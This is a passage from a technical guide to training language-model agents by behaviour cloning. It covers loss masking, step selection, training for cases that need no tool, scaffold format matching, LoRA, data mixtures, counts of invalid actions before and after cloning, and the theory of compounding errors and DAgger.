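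The agent's reasoning and commands get a 1. The instructions, the task and the observations get a 0, but they remain in the context, so the model still learns to choose its command based on what it has seen. This loss differs slightly from the one in the first section because it averages over tokens rather than steps, which gives long steps more weight.

Mistakes in the mask are easy to make, and they are hard to notice because training runs normally and the loss still falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in post-training, recommends building the mask segment by segment as the software assembles the run, then automatically checking that the mask is as long as the token sequence, contains only zeros and ones, and isn't all zeros. A builder should also print the tokens marked 1 for a few examples and check that they include only text the agent wrote.

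### One command before and after training

In the earlier invented example, an agent is at a desk with a mug on it. The demonstrated command is "take mug 1 from desk 1", and the untrained model gives it a probability of 0.12. For simplicity, each word or number counts as one token, and a final token ends the command.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
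| take | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| mug | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| from | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| desk | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| end | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Whole command | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The loss for each token is $-\ln p$. In the bottom row, the total loss is the sum of the token losses, which equals $-\ln$ of the product of the token probabilities, so a product of 0.12 gives $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.12$. The average loss over the seven tokens falls from 0.30 to 0.025.

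About three-quarters of the initial loss comes from the first token, where the model chooses between "take" and openings such as "pick" and "go". If "take" starts with probability 0.20 and "pick" with 0.25, a gradient step raises the score of "take" in proportion to $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$ and lowers the score of "pick" in proportion to 0.25. The probabilities of the later tokens barely change because the model already predicted them well.

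The effect of training on behaviour depends on the decoding method. Before training, greedy decoding starts with "pick" and never produces the command. After training, greedy decoding always produces the command, but sampling still fails to produce it 16% of the time.

When the model reasons before giving a command, few of the tokens in the loss belong to the command. If 193 tokens of reasoning precede a seven-token command, the command makes up 3.5% of them. The average loss can then be low even though the model still predicts commands poorly, so it helps to log the loss on command tokens separately.

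### Training on observations too

Suppose that on the next step the agent walks to a shelf, and the environment lists what is on it in 40 tokens. The model can't know the contents in advance, so say its average loss on them is 1.5 per token. If these tokens aren't masked, they add 60 to the total loss, compared with 2.12 for the command that takes the mug, so most of the training goes into guessing what is on shelves. A model trained on observations may also write the environment's reply itself if the software fails to stop it at the end of its command.

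Singhal and colleagues compared the two masks in 100-billion-token training runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning. The model trained on actions alone fixed 37.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on tool outputs as well. Their explanation is that predicting long, noisy file dumps and test logs may take capacity away from learning the agent's own actions.

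*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm in a smaller experiment. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 command-line runs, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% on a single attempt when trained with observations masked and 4.4% when trained without the mask. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% with the mask and 7.9% without it.

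The difference appeared after reinforcement learning, when the 4-billion-parameter model that had trained on observations reached 7.2%, compared with 5.6% for the one trained on actions alone. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on observations did slightly worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Training on actions alone had also left the models worse at predicting the terminal's output than they were before any fine-tuning, which may have made their exploration less effective.

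The two studies differ in training stage, amount of data and what followed, and the large loss that Singhal and colleagues report comes from one run with an early version of their recipe. Masking observations is the safer default for an agent that will be deployed straight after cloning. If reinforcement learning will follow, a builder could try both masks, since both use the same data.

### ATLAS: choosing which steps to train on

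The mask can also leave out some of the agent's own steps. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a few steps decide whether a run succeeds and that the model can already manage most of the others. They also argue that training on every step makes the model pick up the demonstrator's incidental habits.

The method uses GPT-4o to read each successful run, summarise its plan, and mark at most 30% of the steps as critical. These are steps where the agent forms a plan, picks out an important observation, takes a decisive action or corrects an earlier mistake. The whole run stays in the context, but only the marked steps count towards the loss. The model must still process all of the text, so the method saves much less than 70% of the computation.

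The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on runs from ten environments, including ALFWorld, a web shop and several games. They then tested it in those environments and in four new ones. The table gives average scores.

| Steps in the loss | Ten training environments | Four new environments |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30% chosen by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
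| 30% chosen at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% that GPT-4o did not choose | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| 30% that the model found hardest to predict | 53.2 | 22.1 |

In the training environments, training on the steps GPT-4o chose clearly beat training on randomly chosen steps. In the new environments, it was only 0.3 points ahead, so most of the small gain there over training on every step seems to come from using fewer steps rather than from choosing the right ones. With 20% or 10% of the steps, GPT-4o's choice led by about two points in the new environments, but in the training environments it led by only 1.3 points with 20% and 0.3 points with 10%.

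The 5.4-point gain is also uneven. ALFWorld rose by only 1.5 points, while a film-database task rose from 75 to 90 and accounted for more than a quarter of the total gain. That task's scores move in steps of five, so the agent probably solved just three more of 20 test problems.

Training on the steps the model predicted least accurately produced the worst agent of all, as the last row of the table shows. A step can be hard to predict because it matters or because the demonstrator did something odd.

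Chen, Li and colleagues also tried choosing steps without a judge. They ran an agent five times from each step of a demonstration and marked the steps where its average reward jumped. In the two environments tested, agents trained on these steps scored almost the same as agents trained on GPT-4o's choices. However, the researchers estimated that this method would take at least 650,000 model calls for 2,000 runs of 25 steps. When Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the score on the grid game BabyAI fell from 78.9 to 67.2.

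For a first base agent, training on every valid step is simpler and gets most of the benefit. Step-level control of the loss is the part of ATLAS most worth borrowing. A builder also needs it to train on a recovery without training on the mistake before it.

### Agent-FLAN: when the right action is not to use a tool

Demonstrations of tool use rarely show a request being answered without a tool. A model trained only on them can learn that every request, even a greeting, needs a tool, and may call one that doesn't exist. *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this in Llama 2 models by changing the training data in three ways.

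Agent data at the time usually followed a rigid template, with labelled lines for the thought, the action and its inputs. During training, the loss on the template fell to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54, so the model had memorised the format well before it learned the decisions. They therefore rewrote 90% of the data as ordinary conversation and kept the template for the rest. Next, they sorted the data by skill and gave more weight to reasoning than to picking a tool's name, which the model learned quickly. Together, these changes raised the score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, from 61.8 to 66.3 with slightly fewer training tokens.

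The third change added "negative samples", built from 761 user requests in an existing tool-use dataset. In some, the user asks for something that needs a tool, but none is available, and the correct reply is to say so. In others, tools are available, but the correct reply is plain text.

They tested the effect on 1,845 conversations. Where the correct reply was plain text, they searched the model's reply for signs of a tool call, such as "Action:" or "I will use".

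| 7-billion-parameter model | Labelled tool call where none belonged (%) | Other tool-call wording where none belonged (%) | T-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 21.7 | 21.0 | 27.4 |
| AgentTuning, an earlier recipe | 18.1 | 14.0 | 61.8 |
| Agent-FLAN without negative samples | 15.6 | 13.5 | 66.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 9.9 | 11.9 | 66.0 |

The negative samples cut the first kind of error by more than a third and the second by about an eighth, with almost no loss in tool use. But the test is narrow, because a keyword search can detect an unnecessary tool call but not a misread room or an invented sofa. The idea should carry over to other environments. For example, a household agent could train on some tasks whose object doesn't exist, with a demonstrator that searches and then reports that the object is missing. The *Agent-FLAN* experiments don't show how well that would work.

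### Matching the format used in deployment

The software that prompts an agent and runs its tools, often called a scaffold, determines what the model reads and how it must write its commands. *SERA* (2026), a project on training coding agents, treats the ability to reliably produce valid tool calls as a precondition for working as a coding agent.

The Qwen team collected runs in six scaffolds and found that training on runs from one did not transfer strongly to the others. They also tested whether released models could follow the tool-call formats of five coding tools. GLM-4.7 formatted 100% of its calls correctly in one tool and 0% in another. With the amount of training data held constant, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the data included more tool-call templates.

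Singhal and colleagues saw the same pattern with runs from more than ten scaffolds. Adding their extra training stage before fine-tuning improved the NVIDIA model by 3.8 points in their usual test scaffold, and by 19.0 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where its score had started much lower. They didn't train on the same number of runs from a single scaffold for comparison, so the variety of scaffolds may not account for all of the improvement.

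An agent that will only ever run in one system needs one format, and the training examples should match it exactly. The surest way is to have the same code build the training examples and the live prompts, and then compare the two token by token. Differences that are easy to miss include:

- how many past steps the prompt shows, and whether it includes the agent's earlier reasoning
- whether it lists the admissible actions
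- how it reports a rejected command
- which token ends the agent's turn.

If the format may change, the builder should vary it in training. Repetition can affect content as well as form. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes synthetic question-and-answer data that always gave people's dates along with their ages. After seeing one example that contained a lifespan, the model answered a question about how old the poet Lermontov was with "1814–1841". Rewording the training data removed the effect in the cases the developers tested.

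### General data and the size of the update

A model trained only on household commands can get worse at other skills, including the reading and reasoning that the household tasks need. Researchers usually guard against this by mixing in other data. *Agent-FLAN* uses equal parts of agent runs and general conversation, and *ZGCM-1* reports substantially better agent performance when general instruction data is included. Singhal and colleagues draw 20% of their mixture from the model's original pretraining data. After training on 65 billion tokens, the larger of their two models stayed within 1.2 points of its starting scores on knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense. Raising the share to 40% brought no clear benefit.

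Mixing doesn't protect against a learning rate that is too high. In a test on the smaller model, the score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 79.7 to 78.8 at the lowest of three learning rates and to 61.7 at the highest, which was five times the lowest.

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how much of the model can change. A full update adjusts every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

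$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has 16.8 million numbers to learn. With $r = 16$, LoRA has $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$, or 0.8% as many. This greatly reduces the memory needed for gradients and the optimiser's records, and a builder can recover the original model by removing the correction.

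LoRA's small correction can disturb the base model less, but it also limits how much the agent can learn. For a few thousand runs in one environment, where the model mostly has to learn a command format and some routines, LoRA is a sensible first try. A full update makes more sense for hundreds of thousands of varied runs. If a LoRA agent can't fit even its training demonstrations, a higher rank is the next thing to test.

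### Checking on new tasks

The builder should set test tasks aside before generating any demonstrations, because splitting the finished recordings at random could put runs of the same task in both the training and test sets. Caccia and colleagues test generalisation to new instances of familiar tasks and to entirely new tasks, and *ATLAS* also tests generalisation to new environments. In ALFWorld, the 134 test games in new rooms cover new instances of familiar tasks. To test entirely new tasks, a builder could leave one of the six task types out of training.

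One way to measure progress is to test how well the model predicts unseen demonstrations, which requires no live runs. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, includes this test and reports the result in bits per byte, the model's total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. Singhal and colleagues found that such scores improved with training but didn't track the finished agents' results closely enough to guide decisions, so they rely on short fine-tuning runs followed by tests on real tasks.

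Caccia and colleagues compared several learning rates and found that the one whose model predicted the demonstrations worst produced the best agent on new instances of familiar tasks. In another of their runs, the agent did best after 5,120 training samples and then collapsed. By 10,240 samples it had nearly stopped writing reasoning, and whenever the task was to change the current user, it began by clicking an element called "a324". It was copying the example action in its prompt, regardless of what was on the page. Live tests of each saved checkpoint would catch this collapse, and the measures of invalid and hallucinated actions described earlier would show what kind of failure it was.

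### How much laboratories use in 2026

Many laboratories now add demonstrations, in the form of recorded agent runs, during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small model built for agent work, describes one such stage. The model's score on a test of agent skills rose markedly within the first 34 billion tokens and then more slowly. Developers at Yandex found that strong agent performance required more than examples of reasoning, and that adding tool use before fine-tuning improved both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed.

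| Model | Stage | Amount of agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA) | Mid-training | Over 1 million runs, 39 billion tokens; 10% of the mixture |
| IQuest-Q1 | Mid-training | Runs on over 1 million task instances, keeping the valid and complete ones |
| Youtu-LLM | Mid-training | A 340-billion-token stage devoted to agent skills |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mid-training | Runs on tasks from a pool that includes about 800,000 synthetic ones |
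| ZGCM-1 | Fine-tuning | 20,217 web-research runs and 60,014 software runs, plus command-line runs |

These recipes apply the same filters as a small project would, on a larger scale. The Qwen team removes runs that failed, did not end properly or contained malformed tool calls. NVIDIA reserves its best runs for fine-tuning and uses the rest, including runs by older teacher models, in mid-training. It caps their share at 10–15%, partly because too much such data can make later reinforcement learning less effective.

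A small project needs far less data, because it starts from a model that has already had this training. *Agent-FLAN* used 24,703 samples, only 336 of them from ALFWorld. The first quarter of the data produced the largest share of its improvement on a question-answering test.

Mid-training also complicates any comparison of an agent before and after cloning. Today's "base model" may already have been trained on a million agent runs. If cloning then has little effect on how often it takes invalid actions, the reason may be that its developers had already done most of the cloning during mid-training.

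## How far cloning alone reduces bad actions

Cloning can make an agent's commands more reliable without making the agent much better at its tasks, so builders need to measure the two separately. Most papers report only success rates. In *SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark of smart-home tasks, researchers fine-tuned two models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. Success rates changed by −4 to +26 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of request. Those figures don't show whether the models issued fewer invalid commands.

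### Counts before and after cloning

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, counted bad tool calls before and after fine-tuning two Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 demonstrations. To build each demonstration, software chained tools, ran the chain and kept it only if every call worked. A language model then wrote a request that the chain would answer. The tools looked up financial data, research projects, supply chains and songs. The 200 test tasks used the same tools as the training tasks.

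In the table, an invented tool is one that the software doesn't offer, and malformed calls include those with invalid arguments. The last column shows what share of the numbers in the reference answers the agent reproduced.

| Model | Invented tools (% of calls) | Malformed (% of calls) | Tasks answered (%) | Numbers matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 18.05 | 0.45 | 21.0 | 2.1 |
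| 4B, reasoning on | 3.19 | 2.58 | 41.0 | 5.5 |
| 4B, cloned on calls and answers | 0.23 | 0 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
| 4B, cloned on reasoning too | 0.50 | 0 | 35.0 | 5.9 |
| 9B, reasoning off | 17.25 | 1.56 | 25.0 | 2.2 |
| 9B, reasoning on | 0.08 | 0 | 53.5 | 5.9 |
| 9B, cloned on calls and answers | 0.07 | 0 | 86.0 | 8.3 |
| 9B, cloned on reasoning too | 0.06 | 0 | 17.5 | 6.4 |

Cloning nearly eliminated both faults in the 4-billion-parameter model. Failed calls fell to 0.01 per task, from 0.38 for the untrained model with reasoning on. But in the 9-billion-parameter model, turning on reasoning had already removed almost every invented tool, so cloning had few left to remove. Comparing a cloned model with an untrained one that has reasoning off would therefore overstate the benefit of cloning.

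The answers improved far less than the calls. Even the best model matched fewer than 10% of the reference numbers. The agent in the last row made 6.7 calls per task, practically all valid, but gave an answer to only 17.5% of the tasks within its eight turns. It was trained to produce reasoning that a language model had written after the run was over. Such reasoning may draw on results that the agent hasn't seen yet, which could explain why it gave so few answers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

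In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 1,866 runs in six environments, most of them by GPT-4, mixed with ordinary conversation. They analysed failures in three of those environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, an online shop, and a database of linked facts that the agent queries through function calls. They used a set of rules to sort each failed run by its first error, such as an invalid action or a repeated output.

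Most errors before tuning were of these elementary kinds, and tuning made them noticeably rarer. Zeng and colleagues show the results in a chart and give no exact figures in the text. In one ALFWorld run, the original 70-billion-parameter model repeated the same action until it failed, while the tuned model changed course after a failure. In the database task, when the original model hit an error, it told the user to write the missing function.

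The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 2% to 84%. On the database task, its score rose from 0 to only 18.1, while GPT-4 scored 52.1, so making fewer elementary errors didn't always lead to good performance. The analysis also doesn't count invalid commands in runs that eventually succeeded, and it covers only environments that were in the training data.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 already had the necessary abilities and that tuning activated them. Their results on six unfamiliar tasks support this only for the largest model. On a scale where the average model scores 1, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.40 when trained on agent runs and conversation, and 0.98 when trained on conversation alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 and 0.64, so the demonstrations taught it little that it could use on new tasks. The demonstrations also did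 little to fix faults they didn't target. In the *Agent-FLAN* tests described earlier, a model trained with this recipe still made many unnecessary tool calls.

*SoftSkill* (2026) measures repetition more exactly. The researchers trained a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that replaces written instructions, to reproduce 294 decisions by a teacher in ALFWorld. The vectors started from instructions GPT-5.5 wrote. With the trained vectors, a 4-billion-parameter agent's rate of immediately repeating an action fell from 9.3% to 1.5%, and its loop rate fell from 47.8% to 21.6%. It completed 91 of 134 games, up from 44.

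The loops that training removed included one where the agent kept examining a mug instead of picking it up, and another where it kept trying to take a mug from a desk when the mug was on a shelf. Training barely changed how often the agent recovered from errors. After a rejected or malformed command, the untrained agent went on to issue a different, working command 95.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the trained agent. The trained agent still sometimes stalled, and all 43 of its failures ran to the 50-step limit.

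### What remains after supervised training

Most of the errors that remain after supervised training are well-formed commands that are not admissible. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports error rates for a 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned to act in ALFWorld from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In the final tests, 0.5% of the model's replies had the wrong format, while 11.8% contained a well-formed but inadmissible command. The prompt listed the admissible actions at every step, so the model could have avoided the inadmissible commands by copying from the list.

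Those percentages pool several versions of the model. Some learned only from the teacher's full demonstrations, while others also learned from the teacher taking over partway through the student's attempts. The percentages therefore describe supervised training in general, not cloning alone. They also don't show how many errors the training removed, because there is no count for the untrained model.

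Agents that call tools also still take some bad actions after cloning. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports invented tool calls at about 8% after supervised training and below 1% after reinforcement learning. The researchers also listed the valid tools in the prompt, checked each name before running it, and included recoveries from invented tools in about 5% of the demonstrations. The reduction is a result of all these measures together, not reinforcement learning alone.

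NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a narrower measure, how often the model tries to call a tool when the prompt offers none. After supervised training, it did so in 8.33% of samples on one test and 1.25% on another. A small amount of further training on pairs of better and worse replies cut these rates to 0.7% and 0%. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, such pairs include an example of what not to do.

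### Perfect format and illegal chess moves

The largest gap between following the required format and choosing a legal action comes from chess. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,002 positions. Each example contained the board encoded as text, the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish, and an explanation in five fixed parts. Kshirsagar then tested the model on 100 new positions.

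Kshirsagar also trained a version that did some of its reasoning without words, passing forward four internal vectors in place of the first two parts of the explanation. This training was still pure imitation. Each version then went through reinforcement learning, which gave −1 for an illegal move, unreadable output or a false claim of checkmate, and otherwise scored a legal move by how close it came to Stockfish's best move.

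| Training | Correct format (%) | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's top move (%) | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, written reasoning | 100 | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Imitation, partly silent reasoning | 100 | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 100 | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Partly silent reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 100 | 61 | 9 | 0 |

Imitation training produced perfectly formatted moves, but most of them were illegal. Each legality figure comes from 100 positions and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference between 38% and 61% is unlikely to be noise, but the difference between 48% and 52% could be. In a test on 1,000 positions, the final model made legal moves 56.7% of the time and falsely claimed checkmate five times.

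The final model made 23 more legal moves than the first one but no more of Stockfish's top choices, so reinforcement learning mostly replaced illegal moves with ordinary legal ones. A player choosing at random among the legal moves would match Stockfish's top choice about 10% of the time.

The false checkmates show that a model can learn to word an explanation without basing it on the board. The silent-reasoning model justified them in almost the same words on unrelated boards, changing little more than the name of the attacking piece and its square. The average text similarity among these explanations was 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of actual moves. The silent reasoning doesn't seem to have helped the imitation model avoid illegal moves either. When Kshirsagar replaced the vectors with random noise, the model's share of legal moves stayed at 48%.

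The study has no result for Qwen3 before training, so we can't tell how much imitation improved legality. Its results only show how often the model still chose illegal actions after imitation, at least with this amount of data.

### Why format improves first

The cloning loss gives a more consistent signal about a command's format than about whether the command is admissible. Every demonstration puts the same tags around a command, and the commands follow a few patterns, so every example reinforces the same conventions. Admissibility depends on the state, and a demonstration shows only one admissible command for each state it visits.

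The loss also doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal alternatives to the demonstrated move. Suppose two models each give a probability of 0.4 to the demonstrated move in a chess position. The first spreads the remaining 0.6 over legal moves, and the second spreads it over illegal ones. Both have a loss of $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, but if the software samples their moves, the first never breaks the rules in this position and the second does so 60% of the time. Cloning can still teach the rules, because a model that rules out illegal moves has more probability to give to the demonstrated ones. But the model has to infer the rules from many positions, whereas a penalty for illegal moves identifies them directly.

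On this account, a cloned agent should do well in situations like those in its demonstrations and start breaking rules as the states become less familiar. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn tested this in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) with a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote whole plans for eight kinds of puzzle, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The model received no observations while planning, so it had to track the state itself. A plan counted as executable if every action was possible at its step in the plan, and as valid if it also reached the goal.

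| Test problems | Executable plans (%) | Valid plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as in training (3–16 actions) | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Longer (17–32 actions) | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| New kinds of puzzle | 20.1 | 0 |
| Familiar puzzles with misleading names | 0 | 0 |

Very little of the drop comes from longer plans having more chances for error. If the error rate per action had stayed the same, plans two and a half times as long would still have been executable about 99.5% of the time. The error rate per action must therefore have risen sharply once the plans exceeded the familiar length.

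In the same experiments, when Huang and colleagues shuffled the order of sentences in the training problems, the share of executable plans for new puzzles rose from 20.1% to 75.5%, but none of those plans reached the goal. The results also depend on the starting model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model wrote nearly perfect plans for familiar kinds of problem, while Llama 3 struggled to perform reasonably well with the same training data.

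The evidence fits the explanation but doesn't settle it. It lacks a study that counts format errors and inadmissible commands separately, before and after cloning, in an environment whose state changes. The chess results can't show that the difficulty lies in remembering changes, because the model received the complete board each time and only had to work out which moves were legal. The planning results are more relevant to tracking a state, but the longer problems also involved more objects, so either the length or the number of objects could have caused the errors.

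### Where cloning comes close to the expert

If state-dependent rules are the obstacle, cloning should work best where every action is always available and the prompt contains everything the expert used. Schmied and colleagues studied exploration with a row of buttons, a task that meets both conditions. Their expert, the UCB algorithm, chooses each press using only the past presses and rewards, which are also in the model's prompt.

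The training data came from 32,000 rollouts of UCB at 50 presses each, or 1.6 million decisions. One version of the data contained only the choice of button, and the other also contained the reasoning behind it in text. When trained on either version, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had regret comparable to UCB's. Regret is the reward lost by not always pressing the best button.

The model therefore didn't need the written reasoning to copy the algorithm. When Schmied and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning instead, reasoning made a large difference. Without reasoning, the trained model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Enough examples of an expert's choices can apparently replace the exploration that reasoning otherwise provides.

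This is evidence that the model made better choices, not that it produced fewer invalid actions. When the software found no valid action in the model's output, it pressed a random button, so the regret combines the effects of format errors and poor choices. There was also a lot of data for a task with so few actions, and UCB can label any number of new examples with almost no computation.

A builder can also make the state easier to follow by including a summary of it in the demonstrations. The hierarchical agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* uses one model to pick the next subtask, choose each command, and update a short progress note after each command. The model chooses each command from only the subtask, the note and the latest observation, so it doesn't have to find the relevant facts in a long history.

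To train it, the researchers had a DeepSeek model add subtasks and progress notes to expert runs, then cloned all three kinds of output. They report that the cloned agent outperformed the earlier baselines before any reinforcement learning, including GLIDER, Hu and colleagues' agent, which was trained with both cloning and reinforcement learning. The complete method scored 74–78 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 59–68 for GLIDER.

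Agents trained without the progress notes did worse, which the researchers attribute to many different situations looking the same to the model. This supports the idea that cloned agents have trouble keeping track of the state, but the paper reports only task scores, so the notes could have helped by improving plans rather than by reducing invalid commands. The demonstrations also contained annotations that ordinary recordings lack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step-by-step cloning.

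### Covering the states where a rule matters

Some of the remaining errors may come from how a builder weights and selects the data. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) counts a command as invalid if the parser can't read it or if it breaks the specified form. In supervised training, the paper gives command tokens four times the usual weight so that the much longer reasoning doesn't dominate the loss. This reduced invalid commands from 4.08% to 1.72%. Both versions went through the same reinforcement learning before the count, so the benefit lasted through it.

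Weighting can't make up for situations missing from the demonstrations. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 64-million-parameter chess model trained without any replies to check as targets. A check is an attack on the king that the player must answer immediately. When in check, the model gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the attack. Its most probable legal move still matched the move played 63.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained on every move. The model could therefore rank legal replies fairly well without having learned that it had to answer the check.

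When the missing moves were put back in the training data, the probability of ignoring the check fell to 14% within eight training steps. A model can therefore learn a rule that depends on the state quickly, at least if it already knows most of the game. Kshirsagar's imitation model may have made so many illegal moves partly because it saw few positions. Before turning to reinforcement learning, a builder can check whether the demonstrations include the states where each common error occurs. For instance, if the agent keeps trying to take milk from a closed fridge, some demonstrations should start with the fridge closed and show the demonstrator opening it first.

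## Errors that cloning leaves or adds, and how to correct them

A builder can add demonstrations that start with a closed fridge, but only after noticing that the agent mishandles closed fridges. Many gaps in the demonstrations show up only when the cloned agent runs, because its own mistakes take it to situations that the demonstrator never reached. For example, if the agent puts a mug in the wrong cabinet and no demonstration has a mug there, it has no example of what to do next and is more likely to make another mistake. The situations that the agent meets in use then differ from those in its training data, which researchers call drift, or covariate shift.

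### How one mistake leads to others

The standard analysis of drift comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which builds on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the expert's own runs, the clone would choose a different action from the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a short argument limits the damage:

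1. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, it only meets situations that the expert would have met too. The chance that its first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, its error rate at that step in the expert's runs.
2. After the disagreement, that error rate no longer applies. At worst, step $t$ and every later step cost 1 more than the expert's, which adds $T-t+1$ to the total.
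3. Adding up the possible first disagreements gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert.

With a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the bound is 9 extra bad steps. For example, an agent that errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake, and on every step after that, makes an average of 4.2 mistakes in a 30-step run, compared with 0.3 if its mistakes didn't lead to others. In a 60-step run it averages 15.2, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the mistakes by 3.6.

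The bound improves if $\epsilon$ is the clone's error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with a run that the expert controls throughout, and hand control to the clone one step at a time from the beginning. Each extra step under the clone's control adds at most $u$, and only if the clone disagrees with the expert there. After $T$ such changes the clone controls the whole run, so

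$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le uT\epsilon.$$

With a 1% error rate and 30 steps, this bound is $0.3u$. If the expert can always limit the damage from a wrong action to two bad steps, the bound is 0.6. If nobody can undo the mistake, $u$ can be as large as 30, and the bound is 9 again.

A clone with a 1% error rate on situations from the expert's runs may have a much higher one in its own runs, and it can only lower that rate by training on the situations it reaches there. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first clone trains on the expert's runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the clone reaches. The next clone trains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

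### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. The older analysis starts from the average error per step, while theirs starts from the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. That probability is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, a disagreement can lose at most $R$.

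They then show that minimising the usual cloning loss keeps this chance low. Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations by a deterministic expert, and training chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is now the expected total reward. The length of the run doesn't appear. In ALFWorld, where a run earns 0 or 1, a longer task therefore doesn't in itself require more demonstrations. The figure of 9 bad steps also assumed a cost at every step. If only the final result counts, a clone with a 1% error rate over 30 steps loses at most 0.3 successes per run. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than its square.

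The result depends on three conditions:

- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With a separate policy for each step and a reward at each step, the quadratic penalty returns.
- The expert is deterministic. If its actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of $T$ when every step carries a reward. An interactive method such as DAgger can't avoid this in general.
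- Training can reproduce the expert. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert on some fraction of steps, the run length can multiply that error again.

In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between clone and expert didn't grow significantly with the length of the run. But each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. A small language model may be unable to match a large one, and a large model that samples its text is not deterministic. The theory therefore doesn't rule out drift in the agents people usually build.

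Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to run length. In one of the paper's constructions, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A cloned model needs many demonstrations to learn the rule, while a model trained with DAgger can learn the correction instead, in only a few attempts.

### Letting the expert take over

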